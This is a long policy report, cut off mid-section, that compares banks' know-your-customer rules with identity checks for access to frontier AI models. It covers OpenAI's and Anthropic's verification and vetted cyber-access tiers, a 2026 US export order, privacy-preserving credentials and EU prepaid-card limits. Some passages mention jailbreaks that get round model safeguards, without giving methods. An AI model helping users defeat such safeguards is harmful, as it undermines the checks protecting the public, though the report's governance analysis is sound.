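# Prepaid and Anonymous Access to Frontier AI: What Anti-Money-Laundering Rules Show About Customer Identification

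## What customer identification is meant to do

Customer identification means establishing who a customer is before or while serving them. The law requires banks to do this, under what are called know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Money launderers pass the proceeds of crime through ordinary accounts and businesses until they look like lawful income, which is harder when every account is tied to a known person.

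AI companies and governments have begun to want something similar for frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. Someone could use such a model to break into computer systems, or query it in bulk to copy its abilities, and the company running it might have little idea who they were. The same worry applies to compute providers, the companies that rent out the computing power for training and running models. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim drew on banking's rules in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* when they proposed that the US government ensure that these companies run KYC schemes. Banks also have decades of experience with people who get round the rules by using prepaid cards, gambling vouchers, middlemen and other people's names. We need to know what each part of the rules is for to judge whether they would work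 for AI.

### What a bank does with a new customer

KYC is part of a wider duty called customer due diligence. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau in charge of these rules, summarizes the American version in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. A bank must identify its customers and verify their identity, do the same for the people who own or control a company that opens an account, understand what the customer wants the account for, and monitor the account so that it can report suspicious transactions. The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, has a longer list of requirements with the same core.

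When a small import company applies for an account, the bank first collects claims about identity. The European regulation requires a person to give all their names, their place and date of birth, their nationalities and their usual address. A company must give its legal form, its registered address and the names of its legal representatives. It must also disclose any nominees, people who hold shares or directorships on someone else's behalf.

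The bank then verifies these claims in a separate step, by checking them against something the customer did not simply make up, such as a passport, an independent source of information or a government-recognised electronic identity. A web form that asks for a name identifies the customer but does not verify the name.

When a customer is a company, the bank has to identify its beneficial owners, the real people who own or control it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) defines these as anyone who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. A company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners. In FinCEN's example, four people own a customer through two holding companies. Allan's indirect share is 30%. Betty holds 20% through one company and 16⅔% through the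 other, for a total of 36⅔%. Carl and Diane have 16⅔% each. The bank must identify Allan and Betty, but does not have to identify Carl or Diane unless one of them runs the firm.

The weak point is that the bank gets this information from whoever opens the account. FinCEN does not allow a company to name a nominee as its owner, but the bank need not investigate the ownership structure itself. It may rely on that person's statement unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the statement. If an owner does not appear in person, the bank may accept a photocopy of an identity document. Since February 2026, American banks have been allowed to check a company's owners only when it opens its first account, and again if doubts arise or the bank's own risk procedures call for it. Previously they had to check at every new account. The European regulation will also require firms to consult central ownership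 registers.

The bank then compares the names of the customer and the beneficial owners with sanctions lists, which cover people and organisations that governments have cut off from the financial system. It also checks whether anyone on those lists controls the company or owns more than half of it. The bank asks what the account is for and what the business does, and monitoring depends on the answers. If the importer said it would pay two suppliers in Portugal every month, forty transfers to private individuals will stand out.

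Monitoring lasts as long as the account does. It is partly meant to catch structuring, or splitting a large transaction into small ones that each stay below the threshold for a check. Under European law, "linked transactions" count together toward that threshold, but a bank can only add up transactions it knows are linked.

The last step is for a bank to report anything suspicious to a government office, called a financial intelligence unit in Europe. When a European firm cannot complete its due diligence, it must turn the customer away or end the relationship, consider making a report, and keep a record of what it did. If checking a manager's identity would alert the customer that the firm doubts the stated ownership, the firm must skip the check and record the steps it took.

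The extent of the checks depends on the customer's risk. For a low-risk customer, a European firm may delay verification for up to 60 days. For a high-risk customer, it may ask where the money came from, require a senior manager's approval, or insist that the first payment come from an account in the customer's own name at another properly supervised bank.

### Four jobs an identity check can do

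An identity check for AI can serve four purposes, though people who propose such checks often speak as if there were only one. A check that serves one purpose well may be useless for another.

Exclusion means keeping out people who are on a sanctions list, have already been banned by the company, or are in a country it does not serve. It requires a reliable identity and a list to check it against. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on how governments could halt large-scale AI training, proposes that cloud companies check their customers against global watchlists. This check would not stop someone with bad intentions who is not on a watchlist.

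Linking means recognising that several accounts belong to one person. It does not require a name, only something that is inconvenient to get in large numbers, and AI companies already use mobile numbers this way. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* sets a limit of three Claude accounts per number, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets the same limit in *How many times can I use the same phone number*. Anyone who wants 300 accounts must find 100 numbers. This matters for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, because it takes a great many requests. A cap on each customer's usage fails if the company cannot tell that forty accounts belong to one customer. Banks face the same difficulty with structuring, in which a customer splits up transactions to stay below reporting thresholds.

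Tracing means finding the user after harm has occurred. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tracing for the most capable systems, with identity, logging and revocation of access, so that each use can be linked to an accountable party. Tracing requires both a good check at sign-up and records that are kept until someone asks for them. In its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI commits to deleting temporary chats within 30 days unless it must keep them for safety or legal reasons, but it may keep data from banned accounts for longer.

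Customer identification deters misuse only if the person considering it believes that the company could trace them and that a penalty would follow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies on deterrence when it proposes tying access to verified identities, declared purposes and auditable records, with penalties for noncompliance that could range from fines to criminal prosecution. An employee with a career to lose will take that threat seriously, but a team working for a foreign government, out of reach of the courts, has little reason to. Deterrence is also the hardest of these effects to measure, since nobody can count the attempts that people gave up on.

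An identity check may help a company exclude banned users, trace accounts to people or link accounts to each other without helping with all three. A phone number can link accounts without giving the company a name. A passport scan supplies a name, but links accounts only if the company compares each new scan with the old ones. If a banned user pays a nominee to open an account, exclusion has failed, and tracing will lead to the nominee, who may know very little. Linking might still work if the same nominee opens several accounts with the same company.

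### Three ways to reach a frontier model

Even without a formal identity check a provider learns something about its users. How much depends on how they come in.

Most people use a consumer service, a chatbot on a website or in an app, either free or for a monthly subscription. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, people in supported countries can use ChatGPT without signing up, though the company may ask some of them to log in, depending on their location or network. OpenAI still receives the visitor's internet (IP) address, the type of browser and device, the time, and the approximate location that the address suggests. An account adds a name, contact details and a date of birth, and a purchase adds payment information. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* similarly lists a name, email address and phone number at sign-up, and payment information from those who buy something. The main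 difference is that Anthropic requires a mobile number from a supported country for every new Claude account, while OpenAI generally does not ask for one. Both companies have recently begun asking some users for more. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic may ask a small group with flagged accounts for an identity document and a selfie.

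These details differ greatly in how well they identify a customer. An email address is free and proves only that someone can read the mail sent to it. An internet address points to a network and a rough location, and it may belong to an employer, a café or a relay service. A mobile number costs a little money and often leads to a phone company with records of its own. That is presumably part of why both companies refuse internet-based numbers, which OpenAI associates with higher rates of fraud. A payment card is the strongest of the four, because a bank has usually done its due diligence on the holder. The AI company sees only a card number and a billing name, but an investigator with legal powers can get the rest from the bank. In effect the AI company relies on the bank's identity check, which is no help if the card is a prepaid one that somebody bought with cash.

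Software developers use the API, which lets their software send requests to a model and be billed for them. The developer opens an account and creates a key, a secret string of characters sent with every request. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company requires a mobile number before it issues an account's first key but not for later ones. It can then see how much the account uses, when, and from which internet address. But that address may belong to the developer's server, and the developer's product may have thousands of users who appear to OpenAI as one customer. Resellers, businesses that buy access and sell it on, can therefore serve many people unknown to OpenAI through a single well-documented account.

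The third way is to rent computers and run a model on them. The customer might train a new model or download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, so no AI company is involved. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks a new customer for an email address, contact details, a billing address, a code sent to a phone and a valid payment method, without which the sign-up cannot proceed. A chatbot subscription requires similar information, but AWS ordinarily sees only which machines the customer rents and for how long, not what the customer does with them.

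In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed customer identification rules that would have cloud companies record how customers pay and which internet addresses they connect from. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* pointed out that bank identification rules leave out both. An online business has this information on file anyway.

AI companies can see more of what their customers are doing than banks can. A bank sees that a customer sent €900 to someone in another city but has to guess why. A company that runs a model receives the full text of each request, and OpenAI includes monitoring of that content among its measures against fraud and misuse. The company can still know almost nothing about who the user is, whereas a bank more often knows who its customer is but little about the purpose of a payment.

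### Who has to ask

The law requires banks to identify their customers and report on them. AI companies mostly set their own rules on both, in terms of service they can change. Sanctions law forbids them, like other businesses, from dealing with listed people, but it largely leaves each company to work out who its customers are.

The new American state laws on frontier AI do little to change this. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and does not list customer identification among these main elements. Some companies have made promises of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to carry out KYC screening of "users with high output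 needs", but scores that developer zero for evidence that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient.

Banks and AI companies differ most clearly in reporting. A bank that notices a suspicious transaction has to tell the authorities. OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to share personal data when the law requires it, or when the company decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken the law or its terms. In most cases, the policy does not commit OpenAI to reporting the user. A bank that skips a check also risks a fine from its supervisor, while an AI company that skips one has usually broken only its own policy.

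### Two tests for a control

The rest of this report applies two tests to each control. A control is *enforceable* if someone who can be penalised can detect a breach at a reasonable cost. A control *invites displacement*, meaning that the unwanted activity shifts to another route, place or method, if a close substitute is cheap and less visible.

Under the first test, a bank's duty to check identity documents is enforceable. If a clerk opens an account without seeing any, the bank can find the missing record in the file, and the supervisor can fine the bank. The rule against naming a nominee as beneficial owner is much harder to enforce. The customer is the one who knows about the lie, and an American bank that accepted the customer's word in good faith has broken no rule. To detect the breach, the bank would have to investigate every company's ownership, which FinCEN does not require, presumably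 because of the cost.

AI companies often have trouble imposing an effective penalty. Anthropic can easily count the accounts attached to a phone number, so it can enforce its limit of three accounts per number. But if it catches someone breaking its terms in some other way, the penalty it can impose on its own is to close the account, which matters little to a user with a second phone number.

The second test is how users respond to the requirement. If an AI company starts to demand passports, a user who objects might rent a machine and run an open-weight model on it. The AI company could have read that user's requests and cut off their access, but the cloud company sees only a rented machine and a payment. Oversight has become worse, at least for that user. How many others follow depends on the price of the machine and how well the open-weight model does what they want. Little would be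 lost if the user moved to a rival chatbot that kept similar records. The passport rule works for users who don't move because the substitute is too expensive or too much trouble.

A control can be easy to enforce and still be ineffective. For example, a single AI company can easily enforce a passport requirement, but this may mostly send people to other companies if those companies do not ask for one.

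## Identity checks on frontier AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic ask only some users for a passport, usually because a developer wants a newer model, an account looks suspicious, or a security team wants a model that will help it attack computer systems.

### OpenAI's check on developers

OpenAI first introduced identity checks for developers who use its API. In April 2025 it launched Verified Organization, a check that developers had to pass before they could use some of its most advanced models. An "organisation" is the account that OpenAI bills, so a programmer working alone counts as one. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), the developer needed a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offers the API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, as Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access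 to future AI models* noted, and some organisations could not apply.

Despite its name, this process checked a person. OpenAI learned who had vouched for the account, which is roughly what a bank learns about the employee who comes in to open one. OpenAI's current rules, in *API Organization Verification*, go further and allow it to ask for a business check, an identity check or both, depending on the product. In the business check, a company gives its legal name and address and, if asked, a tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with public registers and screen the company for risk. It does not list beneficial owners among the information it requests.

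The identity check requires an original, physical ID from a supported country, and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. This is stricter than the 2025 rule, which would have let someone with one passport verify about four organisations a year.

In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the market research firm Forrester guessed that OpenAI would use the check to block developers from hostile countries, tie each developer to one client, enforce usage limits, protect its models from copying, and connect real people to prompts that got past its safeguards. In the terms used earlier, these purposes are exclusion, linking and tracing. The check is probably best at linking, because a person who wants ten verified accounts has to find ten people willing to show their own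 documents and perhaps their faces, which is much harder than getting ten phone numbers. Excluding people by the country that issued their documents is crude. Tracing reaches the person who verified the account but not the people who use the developer's product.

A developer who fails the check keeps their existing access. This limits the effect of a mistake and gives the developer less reason to leave, but the check therefore protects only the models and features behind it. OpenAI treats ordinary ChatGPT users differently. According to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, it "occasionally" asks them to prove their identity and makes no exceptions.

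### Anthropic's checks on flagged accounts and sensitive features

Anthropic began publishing rules for identity checks a year later. *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), an anonymous user's Diffchecker comparison of two saved copies of Anthropic's help page, includes a version dated 13 April 2026. In the current version, *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic tells users that they may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic does not specify what would trigger such a check.

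For Anthropic's identity check, the user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera for a live selfie. Anthropic refuses scans, photocopies and temporary paper IDs. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The user sends all this to Persona, an identity-checking company, which holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but keeps no copies.

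Anthropic's privacy policy covering these checks took effect on 8 July 2026. it-daily's *New Anthropic Policy* (2026) lists the data involved: a copy of the ID with its number and the holder's date of birth, photographs or video, a biometric template of the face, and the result of the check. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business accounts or the developer platform, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026).

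Asking for ID only when something looks suspicious resembles the extra scrutiny that banks give high-risk customers, and it spares most users the check. But the check then depends on detecting the suspicious activity, so someone who spreads their requests thinly over many accounts may never be asked. Anthropic's page has no equivalent of OpenAI's rule of one account per person, so the checks can link one person's accounts only if Anthropic or Persona compares new documents and faces with old ones.

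Anthropic's identity check mainly serves to exclude users. The June 2026 version of *Identity verification on Claude* listed reasons the company might ban an account after verification, including that the user had created it in an unsupported location or was under 18. The later version drops those two examples and mentions only repeated breaches of Anthropic's policies and terms. A ban is much worse for the user than a failed check at OpenAI, because the user loses the whole account.

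### Vetted access for cyber and biology

AI companies ask the most questions of people who want help with work that could be attack or defence, depending on who does it. A penetration tester who breaks into a client's network to find its weaknesses would ask a model for much the same help as a criminal. In April 2026 OpenAI began to rely less on restricting its models and more on verifying who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations.

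A user who passes an identity check gets fewer refusals and sometimes a different model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often two models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% under the normal safeguards and 2.0% for users approved at the lower tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for the upper tier, completed 95.0%. For upper-tier users, the identity check therefore replaces a large part of the safeguard.

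Both companies now sort applicants into tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Conditions include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defence, such as analysing malware and testing fixes | Approval; hardware security key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack testing and research on flaws | Further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
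| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Security operations, incident response, checking flaws | Identity or business check; secure logins |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits | At most 75 users; background checks; proof of relevant work |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack testing of systems such as power grids | At most 25 users; review in collaboration with the US government |

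The middle-tier requirements in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) are closer to a bank's customer due diligence than anything else in the industry. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services and employ two certified testers. It must also show a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile. These requirements would exclude someone who had just bought a shell company. Anthropic also requires everyone in the programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, with some exceptions for organisations.

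Anthropic can enforce some of its conditions with software. It counts the users in the two upper tiers, and if an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under. For other conditions, Anthropic relies on the applicant's own statements. An organisation attests that it runs background checks on its staff, much as the person opening a company's bank account states who owns the company. Anthropic can punish a false statement by withdrawing access the organisation badly wants, which is a stronger penalty than closing an ordinary account.

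Providers also have to guard against stolen passwords and approved customers who share their access. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI by default accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised model, only from approved networks. Approved users may not resell Daybreak access or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic allows some security services for clients after a separate approval, but it does not yet allow products in which the customer can prompt the model.

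OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology, where the same knowledge can help develop vaccines or weapons. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits its mission. The organisation must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. According to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its strongest biology model, separately and reserves a biodefence programme built around it for vetted partners.

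These programmes serve all four purposes to some degree. They are strongest at exclusion, because the company rejects applicants who provide no evidence, whereas an ordinary sign-up admits anyone the company has no reason to refuse. An investigator can trace misuse to an organisation with a registered address and then, through the organisation's own records, probably to an employee. This traceability also helps deter misuse. Linking matters less when the company reviews applications one by one.

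The value of vetting depends on how much the public can do without it. Irregular, an AI security lab, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, except on long tasks with many steps, according to Riley. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back Astra's strongest cyber functions from the general public when it prepared to release the model. Anyone who can use prompts to bypass the public model's safeguards can also get around the vetting.

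### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government acted on that fear in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and given a restricted group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. On 12 June, the government ordered the company by letter to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

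According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It received only verbal evidence, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that nobody had found a way to unlock the model's hacking abilities broadly.

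CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Customers kept access to the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

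The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, so lawyers relied on reports of the letter. Lawfare, a site on national security law, thought the department was most likely using its export regulations. Under their "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also require a licence immediately, without the usual public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as such a letter.

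A blog essay for the Harvard Law Review questioned whether that theory fits a chatbot, since users receive the model's answers, not the model itself. The letter required a licence for the models but did not identify any answers that contained controlled technology. The essay argues that if the department was worried about answers a model might give in future, that concern conflicted with its own position that potential access does not count as release. The department withdrew the controls before a court ruled on these questions.

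The ban ended in two steps. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity to the government. He kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

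### What a nationality rule would have required

Anthropic did not explain in its statement why it could not cut off foreigners alone. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* concluded that, on a shared cloud service, a complete shutdown was the only practical way to comply. The company's records support that view, since they held names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment details, none of which reveal nationality. A Brazilian student in Texas may have an American phone number, bank card and internet address.

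Identity documents would have helped only partly. A passport shows nationality, but Anthropic also accepts driving licences, which American states issue to foreign residents too. An American who had passed Anthropic's check with a licence would have had to submit a passport or birth certificate to prove citizenship. Roughly half of Americans have no passport, and a birth certificate has no photograph to compare with a selfie.

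Checking nationality alone may not have been enough. US export rules ordinarily treat permanent residents and recognised refugees like citizens. Anthropic's account of the letter refers to "any foreign national" and mentions no exception for these groups. If the usual exception applied, the company would also have needed to check immigration status, which can change.

Business customers would have been harder still to check, because the people typing the requests are not Anthropic's account holders. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to its clients, warned that a foreign employee or contractor might reach the models through a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent. Each customer would have had to find every such connection and identify who was using it, and Anthropic would have had to rely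 on what the customer reported. Anthropic's own staff would have been easier to check, since American employers already have new hires state whether they are citizens.

The order also reversed the usual treatment of people a company cannot identify. A sanctions list names particular people, and a company will normally serve someone it fails to identify. A ban on all foreign nationals excludes about 96% of the world's population, and the company must refuse anyone whose status it does not know. Even a good check makes many mistakes at that scale. If 50 million Americans had applied to regain access and the check had wrongly rejected 1% of them, 500,000 people would have needed help from a human.

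The government partly solved the problem by approving organisations, as the vetted-access programmes do. Around a hundred companies and agencies can go through review in two weeks, but nobody had a comparable way to approve members of the public.

Anthropic's identity checks were probably not meant to bring the two models back, although Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested they might be. Anthropic published the new policy on 8 June, four days before the letter arrived, and the policy left out business customers, whom a nationality rule would have had to cover.

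### Whether any law requires identification

China has the clearest legal duty to identify AI users. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and sound, took effect in January 2023. They require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a mobile or identity card number, and to withhold publishing functions from unverified users. Chinese phone companies must register customers under their real names, so a phone number identifies a person more reliably there than in many countries.

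No equivalent identification requirement appears to apply to users of frontier models generally in the United States or the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to document them and, for the most capable, to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require them to identify their users. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies offer new models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The framework covers the government's access to models, not the public's. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on customer identification was for cloud companies.

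Export law can still indirectly require identity checks, because a company that may not serve foreigners has to find out which customers are foreign. The June letter took effect within hours of arriving. Lutnick's condition that Anthropic report malicious activity resembles a bank's duty to report suspicious transactions, but it came from an agreement with one company. For now, an American firm can choose its own identity checks unless it receives such a letter.

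### The cost to legitimate users

In October 2026 several people complained that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts after they uploaded Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected the complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram. A Russian citizen with a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, wrote that the company had blocked him immediately after he sent his passport and two days after charging him for his subscription. People in Georgia and Armenia reported the same. One of them published a letter in which Anthropic's security team referred to "a large number of signals" that he had broken its usage policy, without naming any.

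Anthropic has not confirmed the cause, and these reports cannot establish it. People whose Russian passports caused no trouble have little reason to post about it. Some of those suspended may have used Claude from Russia, or connected in a way that made it look as if they had. Meduza found that some people with Chinese passports passed the check, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in China either. Still, the bans came straight after the upload, which suggests that the passport played a part, perhaps as one signal among several.

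Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's published rules exclude people in unsupported countries, companies registered in or controlled from those countries, and those companies' employees elsewhere. The rules do not exclude anyone by nationality. If the company does treat a passport as evidence of location, it will make mistakes about emigrants in particular. It would also punish people for answering honestly. A Russian in Tbilisi who expects to lose the account by showing a real passport has a reason to borrow somebody else's.

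Others may not have a document that the companies accept. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. OpenAI requires an ID from a supported country, which rules out some passports. It also accepts residence permits, so a person from an unsupported country may be able to use a permit from the country where they now live. Meduza's account suggests that residence permits matter for Claude as well, because the suspended users outside Russia did not have one from another country. Both companies reject temporary paper documents, which may be all that someone has after losing a wallet.

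People with valid documents can also be rejected. In the OpenAI forum post *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer described uploading an ID and a selfie, seeing a message that the check had succeeded, and then finding the account marked as rejected with no way to retry. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rules, under which support staff cannot override or explain a result. In August 2026 the company did not allow retries or appeals for Daybreak checks. It also admitted that correcting a technical error in its verification process had removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users, who had to reapply with no guarantee of success. Anthropic gives users several attempts and a form for contacting staff. Either route could be too slow for a security researcher in the middle of an incident.

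Users also risk having their pictures leaked, and they can't replace their face as they could a stolen card. Discord, a chat platform, announced in October 2025 that an intruder had got into a contractor's customer-support system. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, which they had sent to appeal decisions about their age. The breach is not evidence of how well Persona protects its files, but the arrangement is similar: an outside firm holds the documents, and staff look at them when someone appeals. Keeping the images off Anthropic's own systems means that a break-in there would not automatically expose them, but it also makes Persona a more attractive target, since Persona does the same work for many other businesses.

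### Proving a fact without handing over a passport

Privacy researchers argue that companies can get much of what they want without collecting documents. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, describes one way to do this. A trusted body, such as a government office, checks a person once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the phone's owner holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else, including which credential it is.

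The phone can also give each website a stable pseudonym for the user. If the credential contains a secret number *s* and the website's name is *w*, the phone calculates *P = F(s, w)*, where *F* is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, and proves that it used a genuine credential. The same person always gets the same *P* at one website but a different *P* at another, so two companies cannot discover that they share a customer by comparing pseudonyms.

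A pseudonym tied to an identity credential would link a person's accounts better than a phone number, and probably better than a passport photo. A company could limit each pseudonym to one account, and a banned person who returned would have the same pseudonym. Both measures depend on the issuer giving each person only one credential. Someone with two nationalities might get two, but a determined buyer could collect far more phone numbers.

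Exclusion works for any fact the issuer has certified. A phone could prove that its owner is over 18, or even an American citizen, without giving a name. That would have spared Anthropic from collecting passports in June, but only if most Americans had already had such a credential, and it would not have covered the customers' own users. Sanctions screening is harder because somebody has to compare a name with the list, so the issuer would have to do it repeatedly.

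The proposal conflicts with the companies' interest in tracing users. If a user gets help with a cyberattack, the company can give the police only a pseudonym. Designers can let an independent body identify the person behind a pseudonym, but only on a court's order. Users then have to trust that body and every government that can pressure it. Without this option, the credential cannot deter someone who fears prosecution more than a ban. A company that mainly wants to stop one customer from opening many accounts could accept the credential as it stands, but a company that offers a model trained to write exploits would probably still want a name.

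So far, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts digital or mobile IDs, including mobile driving licences, according to their help pages. Neither explains why. Refusing a picture of an ID on a screen makes sense, because it is easy to fake and has no hologram or raised lettering for a camera to inspect. There is less reason to refuse an ID with a digital signature that a computer can check, since forging the signature is much harder than altering a photograph of a plastic card. European banks are already allowed to verify customers through a government-recognised electronic identity, and EU countries are due to offer their citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. A European could then open a bank account with an ID that Anthropic and OpenAI would reject.

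## Prepaid cards: how thresholds for anonymity fared

Prepaid cards let people pay by card without a bank having identified them. The buyer loads money onto the card in advance, often with cash in a shop. European and American law have let issuers sell cards holding up to a certain amount without asking for a name. European lawmakers raised that limit in 2009 and have since lowered it. AI companies could adopt a similar rule, allowing small spenders anonymous access and checking everyone else's identity, so it matters whether the card limits reduced abuse.

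### Who could check the buyer

When a newsagent sells a €100 prepaid card, the issuer, a bank or a licensed company, holds the money and pays the shops where the cardholder spends it. A programme manager often designs and markets the card for the issuer, a distributor supplies it to the newsagent, and the newsagent takes the buyer's cash. If the card carries the logo of a scheme such as Visa or Mastercard, that scheme runs the payment network. The card usually gives access to a balance on the issuer's computers rather than storing money itself.

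European law calls this balance electronic money, or e-money, and makes the issuer responsible for customer due diligence. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2016), which accompanied a proposal for stricter rules, notes that the schemes and most distributors have no such duty. The issuer therefore has to carry out checks on customers it never meets.

An ID check can take place when someone buys, activates, reloads or cashes out the card. At the sale, a shop assistant can look at the buyer's ID, but the buyer may be getting the card as a present for somebody else. The Commission considered having shops look at an ID without recording it, as they do for alcohol. It thought this might deter some criminals, but nobody could later have found out who had bought the card. Many cards must be activated online, and the issuer can ask for a name and verify it before the card works. At a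 reload, the issuer can see how much money has already passed through the card. When the holder wants cash back, the issuer can refuse to pay until it has identified them.

Issuers prefer to check customers' identity late, because each check costs money and many cards earn very little. In 2016 the industry put the cost at €2 to €5 per check. An issuer that earned 1% of what customers spent would need €500 of spending to recover €5, and a €100 card that a customer used up and threw away would bring in €1.

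The limits matter most for open-loop cards, which work almost anywhere. European law does not treat a closed-loop gift card for a single chain of shops as e-money, so its issuer has no duty to identify anyone. By the industry's count, gift cards and vouchers made up 88% of the prepaid cards issued in Europe in 2015. General-purpose cards made up 2% but accounted for 28% of the money spent.

### European limits before the Paris attacks

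The EU's directive of 2005 let issuers skip the identity check for a card that could not be reloaded and held no more than €150. *Directive 2009/110/EC* (2009) raised this limit to €250 and let countries go up to €500 for payments within their borders. A reloadable card needed no check until the holder had spent €2,500 in a calendar year or cashed out €1,000. The Commission later explained that the increase allowed for inflation and was meant to revive a market that had "not really taken off".

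Each country could decide whether to use the exemption, and all but three did. Spain required identification from the first euro. Germany went nearly as far in 2012 by limiting anonymous e-money to €100 per calendar month. Its government had first wanted to identify every buyer, but gave way after the industry and data-protection officials objected. The Commission noted that a strict country could not do much on its own because its citizens could buy cards in the country next door.

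In May 2015 the EU adopted its fourth anti-money-laundering directive, *Directive (EU) 2015/849*, which countries had to apply by June 2017. Article 12 kept the €250 limit on stored value but added conditions. An anonymous card could buy only goods and services, so holders could no longer send each other money. Nobody could load it with anonymous e-money, and the issuer had to monitor transactions. Any cash withdrawal above €100 required an identity check.

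The directive replaced the yearly limit on reloadable cards with one of €250 a month, and made the exemption available only if the card worked in only one country. Twelve months at €250 come to €3,000, slightly more than the old yearly limit of €2,500, but the old rule let someone spend the whole amount in a week.

### The card in the Paris investigation

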